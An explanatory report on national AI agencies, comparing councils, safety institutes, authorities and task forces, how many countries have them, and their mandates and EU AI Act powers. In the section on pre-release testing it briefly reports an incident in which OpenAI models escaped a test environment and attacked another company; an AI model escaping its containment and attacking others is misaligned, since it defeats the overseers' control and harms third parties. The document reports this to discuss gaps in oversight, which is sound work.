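# National AI agencies: does their spread strengthen or dilute oversight?

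## What is a national AI agency, and how could more of them help or harm oversight?

A national AI agency is a public organisation that a government creates or designates mainly to deal with artificial intelligence. These agencies can be very different, such as a panel of outside advisers, a laboratory that tries to make new models misbehave, or an office that can fine a company. "AI body" is the neutral term for all of them. Most date from 2023 or later. Before that, governments relied on sector regulators, which oversee fields such as medicines, banking and data protection, and whose rules also cover AI used in those fields. Few of these regulators had staff who could examine frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, which a small number of companies build.

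People disagree about whether the spread of AI bodies improves oversight, which here means public officials' ability to find out what developers are doing and make them change it. More bodies could bring more expertise and independent checks, but they could also spread the same few experts over more offices and leave nobody clearly in charge.

### Four types of AI body

An **AI council** advises ministers or coordinates ministries but cannot issue binding decisions. One example is Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 2 October 2026 with members including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a small team in the Privy Council Office supports the council, while ministers and departments remain accountable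 for decisions. The council's brief runs from AI safety to adoption and "national champions", so it advises on both restraining and promoting the industry.

An **AI safety institute** is a technical organisation, which Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* defines as a state-backed entity that evaluates AI systems, does safety research and passes information between governments, companies and academics. Kore and Dhawan add that these institutes generally lack regulatory power. The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

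An **AI authority** can bind companies by law. The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks) under the EU's 2024 AI Act. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison of the early institutes by the Brussels think tank CFG, the AI Office was the only one with regulatory powers.

The last type is the **executive task force**, a group of senior officials whom a head of government picks to coordinate departments, often with a deadline. President Trump announced the US "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.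 They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

Some bodies change type or combine more than one. The UK institute began as a task force. The EU AI Office belongs to the international network of safety institutes, although its main job is enforcement. CFG argued that it was badly placed to do both testing and enforcement because developers may be less open with a tester that can also punish them.

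### What an overseer can do

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can break into hospital computer systems. To prevent harm, an overseer first has to learn that the model exists and what its developer knows about it. It also needs a standard for how much hacking ability is unacceptable. Someone other than the developer must then test the model against that standard, because the developer benefits from a favourable result. If the model fails, the overseer must be able to order a change, such as a fix, a delay or restricted access, and to punish the company if it refuses.

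These five functions (gathering information, setting standards, testing, ordering changes and punishing) depend on one another, and they are spread very unevenly across the four types of body.

| Type and example | Gather information | Set standards | Test | Order changes | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council (Canada's National Council) | What people volunteer | Recommends | No | No | No |
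| Institute (UK AI Security Institute) | What developers agree to share | Publishes methods and guidance | Yes, if the developer grants access | No | No |
| Authority (EU AI Office) | Can demand documents | Draws up codes of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, by fines |
| Executive task force (US Super Intelligence Force) | Asks companies, commissions reports | Negotiates pledges | Leaves it to others | No known power | No known power |

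The institute's testing depends on voluntary access, meaning that developers choose to let a public body test their models and have no legal duty to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece broadly friendly to the UK institute, note that it cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Its tests also don't certify that a model is safe. Kore and Dhawan list its methods as automated checks of a model's abilities, red-teaming (experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour), studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and trials of models that act on their own.

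An institute can shape standards even without legal authority. The UK institute published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. If everyone measures with the same tool, its makers have some influence over what counts as a good measurement.

The task force is the hardest type to classify. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump had not said what powers it would have when he announced it. On 15 October its members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day clock. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, they also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. In early December they obtained more concrete commitments. Stan (2026), in *White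 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Still, the White House can apply pressure that a council cannot, because it buys from these companies and its task force includes the chairman of a consumer-protection agency that can sue.

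### How the wave arose

The first AI bodies came out of industrial policy. Canada and China both adopted national AI strategies in 2017, and other governments followed, usually with a council to advise on research, skills and investment. The work of these councils did not include testing private laboratories' products. Canada, for example, set up its Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in 2019 to help the country build on its strengths and find opportunities for growth.

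In April 2023 the UK government formed a task force on foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, early access to their models. In November he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the British institute as the first of its kind, whose aim was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its founders wanted the state to know what was coming but left open what it would do with that knowledge.

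Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science, and the US commerce secretary launched a network of institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the initial members as the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Several had no institute yet. The Seoul statement suggested activities that the network "may include", such as shared research and joint evaluations, but set no specific goals, so joining required little of a government.

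By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments were talking mainly about economic opportunity. The same month, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

AI safety institutes spread through imitation and diplomacy, but the EU increased the number of AI authorities by law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gave the European Commission powers over general-purpose models and required every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and enforces the Act nationally. Spain had already created a dedicated agency in 2023, while other governments gave the role to existing regulators.

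### Why more bodies might help

The most immediate argument for national AI agencies is expertise. A specialist agency can hire people who have trained frontier models more easily than a medicines regulator or a bank supervisor can, and there would be little sense in each regulator trying. The UK institute had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories by its first progress report, which CFG dates to 81 days after the institute's founding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release while paying lower salaries than industry. This is good evidence that a government can build such a team, but weaker evidence that ten governments can, because the UK moved first and spent far more than most.

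Advocates also want a clear point of responsibility. Saudi Arabia makes this case for the AI offices it is setting up inside its own government entities. OECD's *Government AI Offices* (2026) summarises its argument that departments adopting AI piecemeal duplicate spending, apply inconsistent standards and leave bias and security flaws unmanaged, so each entity needs one office responsible for AI. The scheme concerns governments' own use of AI, not the policing of developers, but the same reasoning supports giving oversight to one office with a clear remit. Each further office with a similar remit weakens that case.

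Then there is the value of several independent checks. Two teams testing the same model may catch different faults, and if politicians silence one, the other can still speak. CFG also heard from some laboratories that they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, which suggests that institutes can compete on quality. (A developer that picks its own examiner may also pick for worse reasons.)

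Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how, in September 2026, the White House asked frontier laboratories to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British testers regained access after 17 days, and the US agencies kept testing. But one government had been able to interrupt another's testing just by asking, because access was voluntary and the companies were American. Two agencies therefore offer less protection if both depend on the same companies' consent than if each can require access.

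### Why they might not

Skilled staff are scarce. CSIS observed in 2024 that the G7, the United Nations, the OECD, the standards organisations and the new network were all drawing on a small community of officials who could credibly claim expertise in AI governance. Kore and Dhawan report that several institutes struggle to attract and keep technical people because frontier companies pay so much more. CFG found that more than 104 days after its launch, the EU AI Office still had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. A new body helps if it draws in people who would not otherwise have joined public service, but if it hires from existing bodies, it only spreads the same staff across more teams.

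Adding more bodies can also make it less clear who is responsible. Canada's industry department, ISED, lists the National Council of 2026 beside the Advisory Council of 2019 and a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group that followed the launch of the country's safety institute in November 2024. A strategy task force from 2025 has finished its work. The department says the National Council will "build on, rather than replace" the older groups. Seven weeks later, another council followed, this one for AI and culture, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). The harm is probably small, because all four remaining groups only advise and ministers still make the decisions.

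Shared power to act is a more serious matter. A US executive order of June (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the secure deployment of frontier models jointly to the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, in consultation with several White House officials. Four months later the president added the Super Intelligence Force. Joint assignment makes some sense because the Treasury knows banks and the NSA knows codebreaking, but it also lets each department assume that another is dealing with a problem.

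Finally, an agency can be symbolic, announced so that the government is seen to act. Kore and Dhawan report a stronger worry among critics, who think safety institutes may delay or replace stricter regulation. Defenders reply that regulation would be clumsy without the technical knowledge institutes supply. The two sides disagree about whether an institute makes binding law more likely, and Britain offers evidence for both. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that make the most advanced models, but more than two years later the institute still had no power to compel anyone. Then, in October 2026, ministers tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The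 clause came within weeks of the 17-day loss of access. If that loss prompted it, the institute did lead towards binding law, but only after voluntary access had visibly failed.

### Four tests

A new AI body may close a gap in oversight while drawing staff from an older one, so the number of bodies in a country doesn't show whether its oversight is stronger. Four questions help identify these trade-offs.

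*Coverage* means whether anyone is responsible for each risk. When the UK institute changed its name, it also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. That leaves a gap unless another regulator covers biased systems and has the means to do so. Coverage therefore depends on all of a country's overseers, including sector regulators, and can't be judged from one body's mandate.

*Capacity* is the ability of the responsible people to judge the risk. Staff numbers and budgets are rough guides to it, but access to models and the state of the science matter at least as much. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who warn that developers can game tests by training a model on the test questions, and that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. Even a well-staffed institute may therefore learn little about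 the next version of a product by testing the current one.

*Coherence* means that the bodies agree on who acts. Their roles can overlap if everyone knows who leads, which matters most in an emergency. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were still working out in October how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. A Prime Minister's AI Taskforce was leading wider work at the same time.

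*Consequence* is whether anyone can make a developer change something it would otherwise have left alone. Legal power is the most direct way to do this, but an authority that never uses its powers may achieve less than a tester whose findings a company takes seriously. The effect of voluntary arrangements is hard to judge because companies tend to agree to what they already intended to do. The June order in the United States encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and developers may decline in either case. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The institute testing their models at the time had no power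 to enforce this.

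## How many countries have created AI bodies?

Nobody has published a worldwide census of AI bodies. Lists that name individual countries show at least 37 with a public body for AI. Adding European states that mostly gave the work to existing regulators raises the count to 46. Both numbers are minimums because the lists largely omit Africa, the Middle East and much of Asia. Published totals range from 10 to several hundred because their compilers variously counted countries, organisations, members of a club or policy documents.

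### The OECD survey

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, asks governments whether they have a public body that provides regulatory oversight of AI in the public sector or ethical advice on it. Its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* reports that 30 of the 36 members with data had at least one such body, compared with 24 of 33 in 2023. The six without one were Colombia, Costa Rica, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Mexico.

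Growth was slower than those two figures imply. The OECD had no 2023 data for Greece, Slovakia or Switzerland, which all have a body in the newer results. Among the 33 countries with data for both rounds, the number with a body rose from 24 to 27.

The question concerns governments' own use of AI, such as software that helps a ministry process benefit claims. A committee that advises civil servants on chatbots is enough for a "yes". Japan's Review Council for the Principles of Human-Centric AI Society, which makes non-binding recommendations, counts the same as Portugal's Specialised Monitoring Committee, which the OECD describes as an authority under the EU AI Act. Of the 30 countries, 28 reported a body for ethical advice and 17 a body for regulatory oversight, with 15 reporting both. The better figure for how many governments have an overseer, as opposed to an adviser, is therefore 17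 of 36, though it does not show whether the overseer has authority over private developers.

The results also cover only January 2023 to December 2024, although the OECD labels them 2025 and published them in 2026. They miss the European authorities that took up their roles in 2025 and every body that governments created in 2026. The OECD notes that Colombia and Japan have set up further bodies since the survey closed. Germany did not take part, and neither did the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

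The same publication also reports that 30 of 36 members had at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector. This is a separate measure from the 30 of 36 above, and an ordinary digital ministry could meet it. The two measures gave different results among six candidates for OECD membership, of which four had a responsible institution and three had an oversight or advisory body.

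### Europe's list of enforcers

The EU AI Act produces a more concrete list because it requires governments to name the bodies that will enforce it. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes a database that the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, published in September. The database covers the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and lists 72 bodies.

Of these 72 bodies, 41 are market surveillance authorities and 30 are national competent authorities, which coordinate enforcement in their country. Twenty-eight are notifying authorities, which assess and approve the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. These figures add up to 99 because some bodies hold more than one role. If each body has at least one role, between 14 and 27 have two or three.

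Cabas Arráiz's list is well sourced, with a primary source such as a national law, decree or official gazette for 60 of its 72 entries. Some of the authorities don't yet appear on the European Commission's portals, so a count based on those portals would be lower.

But 72 is the number of organisations with duties under the Act, and many of them existed long before it. About two-thirds of the countries spread enforcement across existing regulators such as data protection agencies, financial supervisors and telecoms regulators. Some countries that chose a single lead body also picked an existing one, such as the Dutch data protection authority or the Belgian telecoms regulator. Spain, which set up a new agency, is the clearest exception. The number of European bodies that exist mainly to deal with AI must be well below 72, although the database's headline figures don't show it separately.

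The count depends heavily on the question and the date, as a comparison of this list with the OECD's shows. Hungary, Latvia and Lithuania had no AI body in the OECD survey, yet Cabas Arráiz counts all three among the countries with a working division of enforcement duties. Iceland, by contrast, told the OECD that it had a body for ethical advice, but its arrangements for enforcing the AI Act are still undefined.

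### Catalogues and rankings

The OECD's AI Policy Navigator, an online catalogue of initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, doesn't provide a usable global count of national AI governance bodies. Some of its entries are software, such as an accounting system for Türkiye's finance ministry and an AI tool for marking Turkish school exams. Others are bodies, including a task force on healthcare AI under Indonesia's health ministry and an advisory group for the government of the Australian Capital Territory, the territory around Canberra. A reader who filtered the catalogue for governance bodies would still have to decide whether these two count as national AI bodies.

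According to the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator* (2025), the entries come from OECD analysts and from contact points in each country. A government with a diligent contact point can therefore appear more active than one that has more institutions but neglects its entry.

The Global Index on Responsible AI covers far more countries, 135 in all. Financial Nigeria reported that the index's second edition came out in Cape Town on 8 July 2026. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the centre, a South African think tank, hired one local expert per country to gather evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The headline result closest to a count of institutions is that 73 of the 135 countries had adopted a national AI policy or an equivalent framework.

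There is no matching headline figure for oversight bodies. The study treated institutions as one of several signs that a government was implementing its policies, along with budgets, standards and monitoring systems. It found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. A policy is therefore poor evidence that a body exists.

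Other well-known tallies have the same limitation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) maps national AI strategies but advises treating the map as a record of policy intent. That advice is especially relevant to poorer countries, since emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, reports 734 AI initiatives in 78 countries and regional organisations, including 283 government programmes, 224 recommendations, 108 national strategies and 12 laws. The database has no category for organisations, and it includes principles that companies wrote for themselves.

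The ranking that most directly covers AI authorities is the annual index of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation that campaigns for democratic control of AI. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) presents the latest edition, which scores 90 countries on 12 measures, including whether they have an independent AI agency. However, Rotenberg combines the measures into five tiers and gives no separate total for agencies, and a country's tier doesn't show whether it has one. Canada is in the top tier, yet Rotenberg recommends that it "ensure independent oversight of AI systems".

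### The international network of institutes

The number of members in the network of AI safety institutes is the easiest count to establish. After the members met in Seoul in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) listed the same ten that launched the network in 2024, nine countries and the EU.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members agreed on the change in early December 2025 at a San Diego meeting hosted by US CAISI, according to NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency. The British institute announced it on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published a day later, attributed the new name to long-term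 priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

The network and its British and American members no longer have "safety" in their names, so a search for that word would miss them. The number of institutes also differs from the network's ten members, because some governments joined before they had an institute and the EU's member is the AI Office. France is a member in its own right and also takes part through the EU, while Germany and Spain take part only through the EU.

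A newer organisation with a larger membership can add to the confusion. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai and no connection to the network of institutes. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's minister of innovation and technology signed on his country's behalf. A government can join without having any AI body at home, so the 29 signatures are not a count of national AI bodies.

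### One agency, several answers

Spain has one of the world's least ambiguous AI bodies, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of AI (AESIA), which deals only with AI. Even so, Spain has one AI body in some counts and none in others.

| Count | What it counts | Coverage | Total | Result for Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, either type of body | Countries | 36 OECD members, to December 2024 | 30 | Yes |
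| OECD, regulatory oversight only | Countries | 36 OECD members, to December 2024 | 17 | No |
| Cabas Arráiz | Bodies with duties under the AI Act | 30 European countries, September 2026 | 72 | Yes, with AESIA as lead body |
| AI Security Institute | Members of the network | July 2026 | 10 | No seat of its own |
| Global Center on AI Governance | Countries with a national AI policy | 135 countries, to September 2025 | 73 | Ranked 12th overall, with no figure for bodies |

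Spain is among the OECD's 30 only because it reported a body for ethical advice. Its entry for regulatory oversight is "no", although the same publication features AESIA, Spain's AI agency, as an example of an institution governing AI in the public sector. Timing probably explains the contradiction. The AI Act's rules on national authorities began to apply in August 2025, eight months after the survey period ended. A Spanish official could reasonably have answered "no" because the agency was not yet regulating anyone, though another might have answered "yes" because it existed and had the mandate.

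In the European database, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is central to the country's enforcement. Spain has no seat in the international network because the EU AI Office represents it. The Global Index ranks Spain 12th on responsible AI, but the country would still have a national policy if AESIA doubled in size or closed. Spain's total in the OECD's catalogue would depend on what analysts and the Spanish contact point had entered.

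Canada, by contrast, is undercounted. It has four advisory groups and a safety institute, but these five bodies would count as one "yes" in the OECD survey. They count as one seat in the network and aren't counted in the European database. A survey that counts countries misses any body a government creates after its first, so it can't show whether agencies are multiplying within countries.

### Why the totals cannot be added

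Adding the OECD's 30, the European database's 72 and the network's ten to get 112 AI bodies would count France several times. It would appear as an OECD "yes", again as each of its authorities under the AI Act, again as a member of the network and again within the EU's membership. The total would also mix countries with organisations.

Even without the duplicates, the list would mix different kinds of body. Some are new organisations and others are old regulators with an extra task. A council that meets a few times a year counts the same as an authority that can fine a company. Many of the bodies with the strongest legal powers in Europe are older regulators, while many of the organisations that governments created specially for AI only give advice. Counting only new bodies would therefore leave out many of Europe's strongest regulators, and counting only those with legal powers would miss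 many of the new organisations.

The OECD's survey relies on self-reporting, which adds errors that are hard to see from outside. Officials in two countries with similar committees may disagree about whether theirs provides "oversight". Governments also revise their answers. After the 2025 results came out, Canada asked the OECD to correct its entry on who had helped write its AI strategy, and the OECD changed the table. Cabas Arráiz's list is easier to check because it relies on published laws, though a decree that names an authority doesn't prove that the authority has staff.

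The lists can still be merged by country name, which gives the figures of 37 and 46. The count of 37 starts with the OECD's 30 members and adds Colombia, which has set up an advisory body since the survey. It also includes Argentina, Brazil and Peru, which are candidates for membership and each reported a body, and Indonesia, which reported one in data covering 2022 and 2023. The last two are Singapore and the United States, which are not in the survey results but have a safety institute or its successor.

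The European database adds nine countries: Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Hungary, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Malta and Romania. They bring the total to 46 if existing regulators that have taken on AI are counted. The total excludes Bulgaria because it has not yet settled its arrangements.

The merged figure also has weaknesses. Most of its entries come from the OECD, which focused on governments' own use of AI. It also still counts any country that has closed its only AI body since answering the survey. China is missing because no list of bodies covers it, although it has binding rules on generative AI. Saudi Arabia is missing despite its new AI offices. Kenya is missing because belonging to the network doesn't prove that a country has an institute. The true number of countries with an AI body is almost certainly higher than 37.

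## What mandates, money and powers do these bodies hold?

Most AI bodies cannot order a company to do anything. Of the twelve in the table below, which come from the EU and ten countries, three hold legal powers over companies: the EU AI Office, Spain's AESIA and the South Korean ministry that enforces the country's AI law. The other nine rely on persuasion, published research and access that companies grant voluntarily.

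### Founding acts and legal powers

| Body | Founding act | Main job | Strongest legal power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024; powers from the AI Act | Supervises general-purpose AI models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Spain's AESIA | Royal decree, August 2023 | Supervises AI that public and private organisations use in Spain | Investigations and corrective orders under the AI Act |
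| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Enforces the act and promotes the industry | Corrective orders and fines of up to 30 million won |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Government launch, November 2024, inside a public research institute | Tests models and researches risks | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government announcement, November 2023 | Tests frontier AI and researches its risks | None |
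| US CAISI | Commerce secretary's announcement, June 2025 | Tests models, develops standards and defends US interests in them | None |
| France's INESIA | Government announcement, January 2025 | Coordinates existing public laboratories that evaluate AI | None |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Government launch, February 2024, inside a public IT agency | Develops evaluation methods and guidance | None |
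| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Government designation of a university centre, May 2024 | Researches testing and safe design | None |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Government launch, November 2024 | Researches the risks of advanced AI | None |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Ministerial announcement, November 2025 | Monitors and tests AI and shares what it learns | None |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Ministerial announcement, January 2025 | Runs safety research through universities and other partners | None |

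How a body was set up determines who can change it. South Korea's parliament would have to amend the AI Basic Act to remove the ministry's powers, and only EU lawmakers can amend the AI Act. A minister can redirect most of the other bodies with another announcement.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025 and changed its purpose. According to hey.paris, a personal technology blog, its new mission included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The blog argues that the original institute collapsed because it existed at the discretion of the executive, and recommends that Australia write its own institute into law.

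US CAISI has no founding statute, but it still evaluates models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI among the sources for its own estimate that leading Chinese systems were three to eight months behind the best closed American ones by mid-2026. The UK institute has no founding statute either. It survived the change of government in 2024, but ministers could narrow its remit in 2025 without a vote in Parliament. A body set up by announcement can last for years, but its purpose depends on the current minister's support.

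Powers also vary widely among governments that have AI laws. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the policies of eight jurisdictions as of 15 August 2026. They looked at all of each jurisdiction's laws, funding and guidance, because a voluntary framework can be more detailed than a law without imposing any duties.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no penalties for private companies. Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. A company that refuses to cooperate therefore risks its reputation, which may matter more to a Japanese manufacturer than to a foreign developer. The government, not Japan's AI Safety Institute, holds these powers.

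The penalties in South Korea's act are small. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a company, order it to correct a breach and fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large developer could treat such a fine as a minor expense, so the ministry's power to order corrections and the bad publicity of an investigation probably matter more.

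The law firm Orrick (2024) explains that national market surveillance authorities carry out most investigations under the AI Act, using powers from the EU's general regulation on product safety checks. As one of these authorities, Spain's AESIA can examine an AI system on the Spanish market, such as software that screens job applicants. It has no authority over the general-purpose model the software is built on, because only the European Commission enforces the rules on those models. The EU has also postponed several duties for high-risk systems, so AESIA has less to enforce for now.

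Even a body with legal powers may spend much of its time on advice. According to the OECD, AESIA's work includes draft legislation, guidelines for using AI in public services, and practical guides that help organisations work out their duties under the AI Act.

### Guidance is more common than enforcement

The OECD survey, which covers governments' own use of AI, shows a similar pattern across more countries. The OECD asked the 30 members that had an oversight or advisory body what kinds of work these bodies did in 2023 and 2024.

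| Activity | Countries, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Procedural guidance, such as codes of conduct | 27 |
| Technical guidance | 22 |
| Educational guidance | 22 |
| Ethical oversight and monitoring | 20 |
| Enforcement of rules | 16 |
| Reporting frameworks, such as impact assessments | 11 |
| Audits by the national audit institution | 7 |
| Internal audits | 4 |

In eight of the 30 countries (Iceland, Ireland, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Sweden and Türkiye), these bodies only produced guidance. Australia, Denmark, France and the Netherlands reported all eight activities and were the only members to report internal audits. An audit requires somebody to inspect a particular system and check how it behaves, which takes more skill and cooperation than writing a code of conduct.

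Some answers are hard to reconcile. Ireland and Israel reported a regulatory oversight body but no enforcement, while Greece reported the reverse. The Irish and Israeli bodies may have had a mandate they had not yet used, and Greek officials may have counted the work of a general regulator. Either way, 16 is probably too high a count of the countries where an AI body was enforcing anything.

A regulatory mandate seems to go together with stricter controls. In the same survey, governments audited the AI systems they used in eight of the 17 countries with a regulatory oversight body, compared with three of the 19 without one. For risk assessments before a system goes into use, the figures were nine of 17 and five of 19. These comparisons cannot show that the bodies caused the controls, because countries with well-organised digital administrations, such as France and the Netherlands, may be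 more likely to have both.

Governments can also bind their own departments more easily than they can bind companies. Canada needed only an internal directive to require federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about risks, before deploying an automated decision system, and to publish the results. The directive gives Canada's AI Safety Institute no power to make developers disclose anything.

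### What the EU can do to a developer

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers over frontier developers of any body in the first table. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. These developers must all document their models, give information to companies that build on them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

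Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. They therefore cover American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The model in the earlier example can break into hospital computer systems. If its developer released it in Europe, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, would have four main powers.

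**Request documents (Article 91).** The Commission can ask for the documentation that the developer already has to keep, including technical details and risk assessments. According to Orrick, it can also ask for "any additional information" it needs to judge compliance. In the hospital example, it would want the results of the developer's own hacking tests and its reasons for considering the model safe enough to release. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", a less formal discussion with the company. A formal request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

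Under Article 92, the AI Office can **test the model itself** if the documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its advisory panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the law as at 27 July 2026, allows access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. In the hospital example, they could check whether the model's safeguards stop it from helping an attacker.

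**Require changes (Article 93).** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law again calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. If the developer offers a fix during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case.

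Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaks its duties, refuses a request for information, refuses access to the model or fails to make the required changes. The developer has a right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

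The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million if its turnover is €500 million or less, and up to 3% of turnover if it is larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could face up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The maximum fine is thus larger relative to turnover for small developers, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

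The European Commission's *Article 93* limits the general power to demand compliance to Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. That power does not cover the extra safety duties for systemic-risk models, which are in Article 55. The Commission can make a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a company for breaking Article 55, but a fine punishes past conduct and does not by itself make the model safer. The Act's most important safety order therefore depends on the Office's ability to carry out a convincing evaluation.

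It is less clear what the Commission can do before a company releases a model. Stan reported that it could evaluate models before release, but a New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), concluded that the Act generally exempts testing that takes place before release. This left a legal grey area around OpenAI's July incident, in which its models escaped a test environment and attacked another company.

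The newspaper's reading fits the Act better. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission may hear about a powerful model during training. Its powers are still clearest after release, when an attacker may already have the model. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use could stay outside much of the system.

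### Thirty-six people with powers, a hundred without

The unit that would run these evaluations is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people a few days before the powers took effect. According to the New York Times investigation, the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people two months later. The two figures probably describe the same team, with the difference due to a few new hires or rounding.

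Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the number of AI Act officials from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders concluded that enforcement in the next few years would depend mostly on complaints rather than systematic checks. It warned Czech companies that use AI in healthcare and recruitment to prepare for stricter enforcement later.

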